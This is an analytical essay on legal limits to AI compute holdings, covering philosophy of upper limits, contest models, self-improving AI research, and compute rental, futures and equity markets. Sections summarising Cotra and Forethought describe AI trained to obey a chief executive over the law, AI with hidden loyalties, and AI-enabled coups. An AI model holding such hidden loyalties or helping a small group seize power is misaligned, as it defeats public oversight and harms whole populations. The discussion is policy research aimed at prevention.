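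The incentive to help rivals also depends on why a leading company wants to grow. A company that wants more chips to serve more customers may accept a stronger rival in order to expand, but helping a rival defeats the purpose if the company wants to be so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. So the incentive is likely to be weakest for the companies that are most dangerous in this respect. For wealth, Robeyns's doubts about floors also weaken the incentive argument.

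Another drawback of relative caps is that they let all holders grow together. If five companies each hold a fifth of the total and all multiply their chips by ten, their shares and the ratios between them don't change. This may be fine for someone worried about concentration, but not for someone worried about what the largest training runs could produce. Five companies now have ten times the capacity, and the law may have encouraged the leader to help the others reach it.

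### Objections to comparative limits

Under a comparative limit, someone can count as rich in a place where everybody is poor. Harel Ben-Shahar imagines a society where most people live on 5 cents a day and one man has $5. A limit of 100 to 1 would apply to him, though he may not be able to meet all his basic needs. She accepts this result unless everyone is starving, in which case she agrees with David Hume that the rules of justice no longer apply. She says someone with 100 times as much as his neighbours will nearly always have enough to eat, and should share what he has beyond that.

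Caranti and Alì concede that meeting the ratio isn't enough in a society so poor that the worst-off need the charity of the rich to survive. They think people there need a guaranteed minimum first. They also doubt that the refugee in Robeyns's example, who has the only knife in the camp, could influence politics more than anyone else there. If they are right, a large lead doesn't always bring political power, and the absolute amount the leader holds also matters.

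A cap on each company's share of compute works badly in a new industry. The first company in a country to build an AI data centre has 100% of that country's AI compute, even if it has just 500 chips. Under a 30% cap, it could not legally open until it had at least three competitors. Applying the cap only to holders above a certain size avoids this problem. For example, a company might break the law only if it has more than 100,000 chips and more than 30% of the total. This rule is no longer purely comparative, but it is much more sensible than one that penalises a small company for being first.

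Another objection is that comparative limits are just a form of egalitarianism. Huseby argues that limitarianism amounts to a combination of two older views, that everyone should have enough and that equality is useful for other goals. A comparative limit seems more exposed to this objection, because it drops the fixed line that made limitarianism look different. Harel Ben-Shahar concedes that a fully equal society would have no use for her limit. But real societies are unequal, and they can use the limit to decide which inequalities to tackle first. People who aren't egalitarians can support it too. A utilitarian, for example, might accept most inequality and still oppose fortunes large enough to buy a government.

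Robeyns replies to Huseby that egalitarianism can mean very different things. Equality of opportunity might allow enormous fortunes, as long as everyone had a fair chance of making one. Equality of outcome would prevent them but also forbid harmless differences, such as the larger savings of someone who lives frugally. An upper limit can prevent enormous fortunes while still allowing these harmless differences.

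This reply seems right for compute in most cases, since a 30% cap lets one company have thousands of times as much as another. It fails when the number of holders is close to the minimum the cap allows. If exactly twenty companies are subject to a 5% cap, each must have exactly 5%, so the cap requires perfect equality.

The remaining objection is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose the ratio limit is 25, a rich person has 90 units and a poor person has 3. The rich person could meet the limit by burning 15 units, or by giving the poor person 0.6 of a unit, which leaves 89.4 and 3.6. The rich person would prefer to give. But if there were 100 poor people with 3 units each, the rich person would have to give away 12 units in total to meet the limit, which is not much better for the rich person than burning 15.

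Those who value equality for its own sake must say that the burning is an improvement in at least one way, and many people find this absurd. Supporters of comparative limits have an easier answer, because they want to prevent domination. If the rich person can no longer control the poor one, the poor one has gained something even without receiving any money. Caranti and Alì would choose a society without material domination over one with it, even if the worst-off had more money in the second.

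Under a share cap on compute, a leader would usually rather sell chips than scrap them. A company with 5 million of the world's 20 million chips has 25%. To get down to 20%, it can sell 1 million to other companies or scrap 1.25 million. If it sells, it keeps more chips and gets paid.

But buyers for chips are hardest to find during a bust. The firm in the opening case has a million H100s, which is half the total after its four rivals have shut down most of theirs. To meet a 30% cap, it would have to sell 400,000 chips, probably to companies that have just run out of money. If nobody bought them, it would have to scrap about 571,000, and the world's working compute would fall by more than a quarter. Customers would depend less on the firm only because it had less compute to offer them.

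## How a resource turns into power

Compute gives a company power over people only if the company can use it to get something else, such as customers, money, weapons or political favours. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes monopoly from dominance. People have a monopoly when they hold most of some good. A good is dominant when owning it lets people get other goods. A collector who owns nearly all of a country's rare stamps has a monopoly, but he can't use the stamps to get a seat in parliament. Money is spread much more widely, yet it is often dominant because it can buy political office, better medical care and places at good schools.

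Walzer thinks justice should mainly aim to reduce dominance. He doesn't mind if persuasive politicians hold on to political power, so long as they don't use it to get unrelated goods. A government that tried to end monopolies instead would have to keep intervening, because new ones would keep forming.

A government that followed Walzer would let companies own as much compute as they liked but stop them from converting it into power. It might ban AI companies from funding election campaigns, for example. Blocking harmful uses of the chips themselves is harder, because the same data centre can answer patients' questions in the morning and look for weaknesses in a power grid's software in the afternoon, and an inspector outside can't tell which it is doing. Robeyns's doubts about campaign-finance laws apply too, since some influence would get past the rules. Limiting how much compute anyone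 holds is cruder, but it can work against conversions that nobody knows how to block, although how well it works depends on how the conversion happens.

### Goods whose value depends on rank

A law degree is worth less to its owner if every other applicant for the job has one. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call such a good positional, meaning that its absolute value to the people who have it depends on where they stand in the distribution (summarised in Brighouse 2004, *More on Positional Goods*).

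This strengthens the answer to the levelling-down objection. Suppose two families compete for one university place, and the richer one hires a tutor. If the law banned tutors, neither child would learn more, but the poorer one would have a better chance of getting in. Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down a positional good can make some people better off with respect to other goods, and perhaps overall. Devon Cass explains that philosophers have used this feature to argue that even people who mainly want everyone to have enough should care about large inequalities in such goods.

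Compute is only partly positional. A company that trains a chatbot to win customers from a rival needs more compute if the rival buys more. A hospital that uses its chips to read X-rays gets the same benefit however many chips others have. Brighouse and Swift recognise such mixed goods, and add that an unequal distribution can leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. If a government made every holder scrap half its chips, the competition for customers might hardly change, but the hospital could read only half as many X-rays.

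### Influence as a contest

Economists describe the competitive side of a resource with a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which is spending resources to win favours such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that it also suits wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. With *n* holders, it looks like this:

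influence of holder *i* = rᵢᵐ / (r₁ᵐ + r₂ᵐ + … + rₙᵐ)

Here rᵢ is the amount of the resource that holder *i* has. The denominator adds up the same term for every holder, so the influences sum to 100%. The exponent *m* determines how much more influence a larger amount gives. When *m* is 1, each holder's influence equals its share of the resource. When *m* is 2, a holder with twice as much as another has four times the influence. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

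Influence can mean either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that a holder gets. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes one way to model the chance of winning, in which each side makes several attempts and only its best one counts. Suppose rival labs are looking for a better training method, each unit of compute is enough for one experiment, and the best result wins. A lab with 50 of the 100 units wins half the time, which is the case where the exponent *m* is 1. The exponent would be higher if having many units in one lab also made each experiment better.

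Hirshleifer's formula uses the amount of a resource each side commits to the contest, whereas a cap limits the amount each side holds. Holdings indicate what a company could do if it tried, and that potential is the worry behind Icardi's example of the rich man who takes no interest in politics.

Suppose one company has 50 units of compute and five others have 10 each. The table shows the leader's influence with no limit, with a fixed ceiling of 30 units, and with a 25% share cap that the leader meets by scrapping chips. In two of the cases, the rivals have also shrunk to 3 units each.

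| Limit | Leader's units | Each rival's units | Leader's influence if *m* = 1 | Leader's influence if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| Ceiling of 30 | 30 | 10 | 38% | 64% |
| Ceiling of 30 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 95% |
| Share cap of 25% | 16.7 | 10 | 25% | 36% |
| Share cap of 25% | 5 | 3 | 25% | 36% |

If *m* is 2 and there is no limit, the leader's term is 2,500 and the rivals' terms add up to 500, so the leader has 83% of the influence. The ceiling reduces this to 64%. But if the rivals then shrink, the leader's influence rises to 95%, more than it had with no limit, even though it still obeys the ceiling. The share cap keeps the leader at 36% in both cases, because the formula depends only on the ratios between holdings. To stay under that cap when the rivals shrink, the leader has to shrink from 16.7 units to 5, which leaves the world with 20 units of compute.

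The share cap works well partly because there are only five rivals. When *m* is 2, a leader with 25% of the compute has an influence of 50% if nine equal rivals split the rest, and 89% if 75 equal rivals do. A ratio cap works much better when there are many small rivals. If the leader may have only three times as much compute as the next-largest holder, its influence is 11% with 75 equal rivals.

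The formula doesn't account for rivals joining forces. If the five companies with 10 units each act as one against a leader with 50, the leader's influence is 50% instead of 83%. Under the 25% cap, it is 10%. Any share cap below one half ensures that everyone else together has more than the leader, but this helps only if the others cooperate.

The exponent *m* can also be so high that a share cap achieves little. Jia and Skaperdas explain that when the exponent is close to zero, the outcome is nearly random, and as it becomes very large, the side with the most resources always wins. If *m* is 10, a leader with 16.7 units facing five rivals with 10 each has 97% of the influence. Limiting the leader's influence would require the companies to have almost equal resources.

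Another problem is that some companies get more out of their chips than others. Hirshleifer notes that the formula can allow for this by adjusting each side's resources for how effectively it uses them. If the leader under the 25% cap uses methods twice as efficient, its 16.7 units count as 33.3. When *m* is 2, its influence is then 69%, nearly twice what it would be with ordinary methods.

### When the gap matters more than the ratio

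Hirshleifer's main argument is that influence sometimes depends on the difference between two sides' resources instead of the ratio. For two holders, his alternative formula is:

influence of holder 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(r₂ − r₁)))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *k* sets how much a gap counts. Suppose one company has 50 units of compute and its only rival has 10. Tullock's formula with *m* = 1 and Hirshleifer's with *k* = 0.04 both give the leader 83%. If both then triple their compute, to 150 and 30 units, the leader's figure stays at 83% under Tullock's formula but rises to 99% under Hirshleifer's. The new holdings would comply with a ratio cap of five but exceed a gap cap of 40 units.

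A country with no compute, facing one with 50 units, has no influence under Tullock's ratio formula but 12% of the influence under Hirshleifer's difference formula. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits a battle in the open, where both sides know everything and neither tires. He prefers the difference formula when the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets exhausted, because the loser then keeps something.

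A regulator can't look up which formula is right. Hwang, who tested both kinds on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, writes that there is no consensus about which is more plausible. Jia and Skaperdas report that the ratio formula fitted the seventeenth-century battles, but they found few empirical studies. A regulator would have little basis for assuming that cloud companies compete for customers the way armies fought in the Thirty Years' War.

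The battles suggest that resources only partly determine who wins. Jia and Skaperdas describe an analysis of battles since 1600 by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, in which better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, for example from 2 to 3, added about five points. Historians rated the leaders after they knew who had won, so the leadership figure may be too high. Still, a company with better managers or researchers could keep much of its advantage under a strict cap on compute.

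### Abilities that appear at a fixed amount

Sometimes the power a company gets from compute depends only on how much it has, regardless of what its rivals have. Suppose it takes at least 40 units of compute to train a model that helps design a weapon. If the world has 100 units, a 25% share cap limits each company to 25, so nobody can train the model. If the total grows to 200, four companies could each hold 50 and legally train it. A fixed ceiling of 30 units would prevent every company from training it, however large the total becomes.

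If an ability requires an amount *T* of a resource, a share cap of *s* prevents it only while the world's total is below *T*/*s*. Here *T*/*s* is 160 units. If the total starts at 100 and triples in a year, as the world's AI compute roughly did in 2025, it passes 160 after about five months.

A fixed ceiling can go out of date just as quickly, because better methods lower the hazard line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the amount needed for the weapons model fell at the same rate, it would drop from 40 units to below 30 in under four months, and companies could train the model without exceeding the ceiling. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the rate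 for advanced abilities could be very different. But a regulator who wanted to prevent the ability would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

This kind of jump differs from the one in a contest where the largest holder always wins. There, the sudden jump comes when a company overtakes its rival. If the rival has 90 units, a company with 89 loses and one with 91 wins. If both sides then double their holdings, the company needs more than 180 units to win, so a ceiling based on the first contest would not help the regulator with the second.

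Which limit is better depends on how compute is turned into power. A relative cap is usually better when companies use compute to outdo each other, though it may have to be very strict if small leads are decisive. A fixed threshold is better when a certain amount of compute is dangerous in anyone's hands.

### How a small lead grows

The holdings so far have changed only because of a law or a bust. But a company can also spend what it earns from its compute on more compute, or use its models to speed up research into better ones. Whether this makes a small lead larger depends on how quickly big holders grow compared with small ones.

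Suppose a leader starts with 12 units of compute and its rival with 10. Each year, a company with *r* units adds *c* × *r*ᵏ more, where *k* is now the growth exponent. Each case below uses the value of *c* that doubles the rival's compute in the first year.

| Exponent *k* | Leader after three years | Rival after three years | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.6 | 52.6 | 1.10 | 5 |
| 1 | 96 | 80 | 1.20 | 16 |
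| 2 | 1,020 | 420 | 2.43 | 600 |

The companies start with a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 2 units. The gap widens in all three cases, but the ratio grows only when *k* is above 1, because the larger company then grows by a higher percentage each year than the smaller one. In that case, the larger company's influence in a contest where *m* is 2 rises from 59% to 85% in three years.

The exponent could be below 1 if a company serves its most profitable customers first and so earns less from each extra chip. It could be above 1 if large companies borrow more cheaply, or if enough compute lets them automate their own research.

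Fixed ceilings and ratio caps affect this kind of growth differently. When *k* is 2, the leader has 96 units after two years and the rival has 60. A ceiling of 100 would stop both companies in the third year, eliminating the leader's advantage. This makes fixed ceilings attractive, as long as the rival survives long enough to catch up. A ratio cap of 1.5 would restrict the leader sooner, in the second year, but would let it keep 50% more than the rival.

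### Whether a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that rapid growth of this kind could put an AI company beyond the control of governments. She starts from the idea that people need AI to protect themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect AI-enabled fraud, and armies may need it to defend themselves against other armies' AI. In each case, safety depends on how good the defender's AI is compared with the attacker's.

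For now the leading companies are too close together for one to overpower the rest. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability. If capabilities double every year, a company three months ahead has AI about 19% better than its rival's, but if they double every month, its AI is eight times better.

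Cotra argues that human institutions and all the other AI systems might at some point be unable to defend against the leader's AI. The army and police would then depend on one company, which could have trained its AI to obey its chief executive rather than the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The argument is weakest at the step from better AI to military strength. A company would need factories and materials to make weapons, and someone might notice. A government that saw the danger early could take over the company, although this could give the same power to whoever controlled the government. Cotra says a lot depends on how fast AI improves.

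She doesn't propose a cap on compute. She considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, which is what a strict ratio cap would aim for, but thinks this would be hard to do precisely. It would also make the race tighter, leaving companies less time to make sure their AI is safe. She prefers to require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and to require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would check that the companies complied. Both rules are in the spirit of Walzer, because they let a company keep its compute but make it harder to turn that compute into power over everyone else.

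### Whether AI research speeds itself up

How worried we should be about Cotra's scenario depends on whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model with given capabilities, and let *C* be the capabilities themselves. The strength of the feedback is:

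(effect of *A* on new improvements) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on new improvements)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless companies add researchers or compute. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates even without these additions. The total plays the same role for algorithms as *k* does for compute in the previous table.

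Suppose the first effect is 0.3, the second is 0.5 and the third is 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7, so progress would slow down without more inputs. If models became twice as useful for research, the third effect would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.1, so progress would keep accelerating on its own.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues measure real-world AI capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added 9% since coding agents became available, and they think the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule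 out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence is also mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work. It also says that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. These are a company's claims about its own products, and a one-time boost to its researchers' speed wouldn't be enough to start an accelerating loop. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding compute and AI agents also adds waste and repetition. If that is right, the leader's advantage over its rivals may shrink as a ratio even while it grows in absolute terms.

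Compute limits would be more effective if compute is the main bottleneck in research. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility, since labs use a lot of compute for experiments and even a brilliant AI researcher may have to wait for results. A cap could then keep a company from turning better models into a much larger lead. But if AI researchers could find better algorithms with few experiments, a company could still pull far ahead despite the cap.

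The acceleration might also be industry-wide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that shared improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Suppose a 1% improvement in a lab's own methods speeds up its research by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in its rival's published methods speeds it up by another 0.5%. Neither lab could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. The ratio between them might stay the same, in which case a relative cap would not stop either from reaching a dangerous ability.

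### AI-enabled coups

Someone trying to seize a country may need far less than half of its compute or soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could take over a state using AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. It notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. In an army of 200 battalions, three are only 1.5% of the total, so even a strict share cap on each commander wouldn't prevent a coup. But the plotters in those coups also had to keep the other battalions from intervening, so the number they needed depended partly on the forces others had.

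Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build AI with hidden loyalties, which later systems might inherit when AI trains them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

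Compute limits do little about the first two. A company could have 10% of the world's compute and still supply the AI that runs an army's drones. If that AI had a hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive, it wouldn't matter how many chips competitors had. Auditing the AI and buying it from several suppliers are more direct protections, and Forethought recommends both.

Exclusive access depends much more on compute. Forethought expects fewer organisations to develop the most advanced AI as costs rise, and warns that a leader could use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage its rivals or lobby for restrictions on them. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check. An ability that appears at a certain amount of compute may therefore be most dangerous when only one company has reached that amount.

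A cap on each company's share of compute doesn't necessarily prevent a coup. Suppose a company needs 40 units of compute to be able to stage one, the world has 200 units, and the cap is 25%. If four companies have 50 units each, all of them have the ability and may be able to restrain each other. If one company has 50 units and 30 others have 5 each, they also comply with the cap, but only the first has the ability. A fixed ceiling of 30 units per company would prevent the coup risk in both cases. If the ability were instead helping to make a weapon that even a small group could use, having four companies with it would be worse than having one, and only the ceiling would help.

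Limits on companies also don't address how power is divided inside them. Forethought warns that chief executives or senior officials could get access to AI that their employees can't use, and could replace those employees with AI systems. One person might then control all the compute of a company that holds 20% of the world's total. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This is a sufficiency threshold on command. To set it, a government would have to know how many systems a coup would take if the rest of its forces tried to stop it.

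## What buying, selling and renting do to a limit

AI companies often train and run their models on chips they don't own, so a law can limit how much compute a company owns without limiting how much it uses. Suppose five cloud companies each own 20% of the world's AI compute and rent all of it to the same laboratory. A law that caps each company's share of ownership at 20% would allow the laboratory to use all of that compute, because no cloud company exceeds the cap and the laboratory owns none.

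Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. This example scores 2,000 (5 × 20²) by ownership and 10,000 (100²), the maximum, by use. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so the ownership score is only slightly above that threshold even though one laboratory uses all the compute.

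A fixed ceiling on ownership fails in the same way. If nobody may own more than two million H100-equivalents and each of the five companies owns that many, the laboratory can use ten million by renting all of their chips.

Limiting use instead of ownership creates the opposite problem. One company could own all the compute and rent 5% to each of twenty laboratories. The score based on use would be only 500, and no laboratory would come near a 20% cap, but all twenty would depend on that company for their compute.

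A law against dangerous models should count the compute each user controls, because the user decides which models to train. Owners can raise the rent or refuse to renew a contract, so a law against dependence on them should count what they own. A government worried about both problems would need a list of owners and a list of users, with a limit for each.

Renting also lets a company concentrate its compute use in a short period. A laboratory that rents the world's entire supply for one month, and nothing for the rest of the year, uses about 8% of the year's supply. It performs as many operations as a laboratory that uses 8% all year, but it finishes eleven months sooner, and nobody else can use compute during that month. A cap on peak use would prevent this, but a cap on average use over the year would allow it. The law would also have to count reserved chips, or a company could pay for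 chips and leave them idle to keep them from its rivals.

### Selling down to the limit

In the earlier contest example, one company had 50 units of compute, five others had 10 each, and the law capped each company's share at 25%. If the leader met the cap by scrapping chips, it would be left with 16.7 units. If it instead sells 25 units, split equally among the other five, the total stays at 100 and it may keep 25. The table assumes a price of $1 billion per unit and the contest formula with *m* = 2.

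| What the leader does | Units the leader uses | Units each rival uses | Leader's influence | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps 33.3 units | 16.7 | 10 | 36% | None |
| Sells 25 units | 25 | 15 | 36% | $25 billion |
| Sells 25 units and rents them back | 50 | 10 | 83% | $25 billion, less rent |

Scrapping chips and selling them give the leader the same influence, because either way it has one and two-thirds times as much compute as each rival. But a leader that sells also has $25 billion, which it could use to hire its rivals' best researchers, buy data or invest in the companies that bought its chips. If the money paid for methods twice as efficient, its 25 units would count as 50 and its influence would be 69%, so the sale would not have reduced its advantage much.

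The sale still does some good. The rivals have 50% more compute than before, and customers don't lose any. The leader might also get a poor price, since every buyer knows the law is forcing it to sell. At $400 million per unit, it would receive only $10 billion.

If the law counts only ownership, the leader can defeat the cap completely by selling chips and renting them back. If the yearly rent were 30% of the sale price, or $7.5 billion, the money from the sale would cover more than three years of rent.

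How a company gets down to a fixed ceiling makes more difference to its influence. With a ceiling of 30 units, a leader that scraps 20 has 64% of the influence. If it sells them to its five rivals instead, each rival has 14 units and the leader is left with 48%. A government that preferred a fixed ceiling would have good reason to make companies sell their surplus chips rather than scrap them.

### How companies trade compute

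Anyone trying to count compute use would have trouble finding out who rents what. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes its preliminary understanding of the market in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). In that description, buyers mostly pay for access to hardware they don't own. Most of the value is in private two-party deals, whose terms the parties rarely disclose, and prices vary dramatically by provider, region and contract type.

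Large cloud companies also rent from smaller ones called neoclouds. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, writes that Microsoft relies on them especially heavily. Neoclouds often borrow money to buy chips and use the chips as collateral, and he puts such loans at over $20 billion. A single chip can therefore have an owner, a tenant, a subtenant and a lender with a claim on it. If the borrower stops paying, the lender may suddenly own a lot of compute it never meant to hold.

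A company can also arrange to use a data centre that someone else owns. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a separate legal entity to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The entity borrowed the money, backed by Meta's promise to buy. According to Ramzanali, Meta's balance sheet shows neither the debt nor the building. Its auditor flagged this accounting treatment for special attention but approved it. A regulator who relied on company accounts to enforce an ownership cap would miss the site.

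### Cloud services for shares

The largest AI developers have also paid for compute partly with their own shares. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied three such arrangements in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had committed $2.55 billion to Anthropic.

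In return, the cloud companies got shares and some rights to the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also got exclusive or preferential treatment and a say in decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC staff call circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer must spend $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. The investor spends a net $2 billion plus the cost of running the chips, and it holds $10 billion worth of shares.

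The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. Cloud companies might also limit the compute they offer to other developers, or use what they learn about their partners to build competing products. The staff did not conclude that anyone broke the law. They relied on company documents from before October 2024, and the deals have changed a lot since.

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion, as Sharma reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026). Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and receives part of its revenue until 2030. Sharma also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. According to Ramzanali, Nvidia has shares in most neoclouds and in every major AI developer that a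 large technology company doesn't already own. OpenAI has invested in the neocloud CoreWeave and the chipmaker AMD, and buys from both.

Sharma argues that such cross-holdings make the industry look competitive while it consolidates. Emails from a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI partly support this. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that his worst case was OpenAI leaving for Amazon's cloud and then sharing an innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft executives also gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023.

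But OpenAI now gets much of its compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, despite Microsoft's stake in it. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which both own part of it. The deals may even have increased the number of leading developers, because a young company needs someone to pay for its compute before it earns much, unless it has a rich parent that can supply chips, as Google DeepMind does. The shares give the cloud companies real influence over developers, but well short of full control.

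### Blocked exchanges

A government can forbid particular trades instead of limiting how much a company holds. Walzer calls these forbidden trades blocked exchanges. One of his examples is the US draft law of 1863, which let a man avoid service in the Civil War by paying $300. A government can end this unfairness without capping wealth if it stops selling exemptions, because a rich man then has to serve like everyone else. Walzer's list of things money shouldn't buy also includes votes, public offices and court verdicts.

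A blocked exchange only works if officials can recognise the forbidden trade. For compute, governments could block several:

- **Compute for shares.** A cloud company or chipmaker couldn't own part of a developer that buys from it.
- **Compute for exclusivity.** A supplier couldn't make a developer promise to avoid other suppliers.
- **Compute for information.** A cloud company couldn't use what it learns about a tenant's models or finances to compete with the tenant.
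- **Compute for political favours.** An AI company couldn't give free compute to parties or officials who decide its permits and contracts.
- **Compute for use above a limit.** An owner couldn't rent chips to anyone already at the legal maximum.

Ramzanali wants Congress to ban suppliers from investing in their own customers if such investments turn out to be a direct cause of an AI crash. He wants to protect financial stability, since a problem at one company can spread to all the companies that own its shares. He expects AI to still attract plenty of investment under the ban, because suppliers would pay out their surplus profits to shareholders, many of whom would reinvest in the industry through more diversified funds.

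He may be too confident about this. A cloud company accepts the risk of backing an unprofitable developer partly because it gets much of its money back as sales. A pension fund gets no such sales, so it might prefer shares in Google or Meta, which already own compute. The ban could then leave independent developers with less compute and increase the share held by the companies it was supposed to restrain.

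Companies can also look for substitutes. A supplier barred from taking shares in a developer can lend it money on strict conditions, offer it a large discount in return for early access to its models, or hire its best researchers without buying the company. Engineers can carry knowledge between companies, and the FTC staff note that the partnerships may let each side place its engineers inside the other. A company that can't get more compute may spend more on data and talent to get better results from the chips it has.

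These substitutes weaken both blocked exchanges and caps, but they weaken blocked exchanges more. Money substitutes very well for shares, since a loan can give much the same influence, but less well for compute when every chip is already rented. A ban on exchanging compute for shares is therefore easy to avoid unless it also covers loans and exclusive contracts, while a cap on use would at least force a company to work around a real shortage.

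### A market in compute contracts

Several exchanges want to let people trade compute without exchanging any chips. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes contracts on the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract covers 730 hours, the equivalent of renting one chip for a month.

Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and buys 1,000 contracts at $3 an hour. If the rent then rises to $4, the start-up receives $730,000, which offsets its higher bill. If the rent falls to $2, it loses $730,000 but pays less for the chips. The contracts are settled in cash, so the start-up still has to find the chips. In a severe shortage, it might receive the money and still have nothing to train on. For the same reason, nobody can use these contracts to get around a limit on compute.

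CME planned to start trading GPU futures on 5 October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval wouldn't come in time. The US review runs until 8 January 2027. In Europe, contracts on four types of Nvidia chip began trading on 3 December 2026, according to a company press release, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). The release gives no trading volumes, so the market could still be tiny.

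A financial market for compute might reduce concentration. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving this market so that start-ups and academics could get access to compute. If a small cloud company can protect itself against falling rents, banks may lend it more money to buy chips. With more independent owners of chips, a share cap would be easier to meet.

It could also give dominant owners another way to make money from their position. The CFTC asks what would stop a compute provider from moving the price index by changing its advertised rates or withholding capacity. Someone with 100,000 of CME's contracts gains $730,000 for every cent the index rises, so a large cloud company with that many contracts would gain $7.3 million by pushing the index up ten cents, even if it rented out no more chips.

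### Limits on fishing quotas

Many governments already let people buy and sell certain rights but limit how many one holder can have. A tradable fishing quota gives its owner a percentage of the catch the government allows each year. Owners can usually sell the quota or lease it to another fishing company, so fisheries have had the same problem that the owner of a right may not be the one using it.

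Iceland's Fisheries Management Act of 2006 bars any company from owning more than 12% of the country's quota by value, and sets further limits for individual species, including 12% for cod. The cap prevents one company from buying all the quota, but nine companies could own all of it between them. In recent years the ten largest companies have owned more than half.

Much lower caps don't necessarily keep small owners in business either. Alaska's halibut fishery limits most holders to between 0.5% and 1.5% of the quota, depending on the area, but the number of holders fell by nearly half in the first twenty years after trading began in 1995. Some small owners would probably have left anyway, so the fall doesn't show that trading drove them out.

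The rules for the groundfish trawl fishery off the US Pacific coast limit ownership and use separately. A person may control at most 2.7% of the combined quota for species other than whiting, and a single boat may use at most 3.2% of it in a year. These rules are close to what a compute law would need, but a limit per boat is looser than a limit per company because a company can own several boats. A limit per data centre would have the same weakness.

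Share caps are easier to apply to fishing quota than to chips, because the government decides how much quota exists. If a fishing company goes bankrupt, its quota still exists and someone else can buy it. But when a bankrupt AI company shuts down its chips, the total shrinks and every other company's share rises.

### Limits on carbon allowances and futures

A carbon allowance lets its owner emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. California limits how many a company may hold with a formula that depends on the year's supply:

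holding limit = 10% of the first 25 million allowances + 2.5% of the rest

If the total supply is 300 million, a company may hold about 9.4 million, or 3.1%. If the supply falls to 200 million, it may hold about 6.9 million, or 3.4%. The limit is relative because it changes with the total supply, but it doesn't depend on how much the company's rivals hold.

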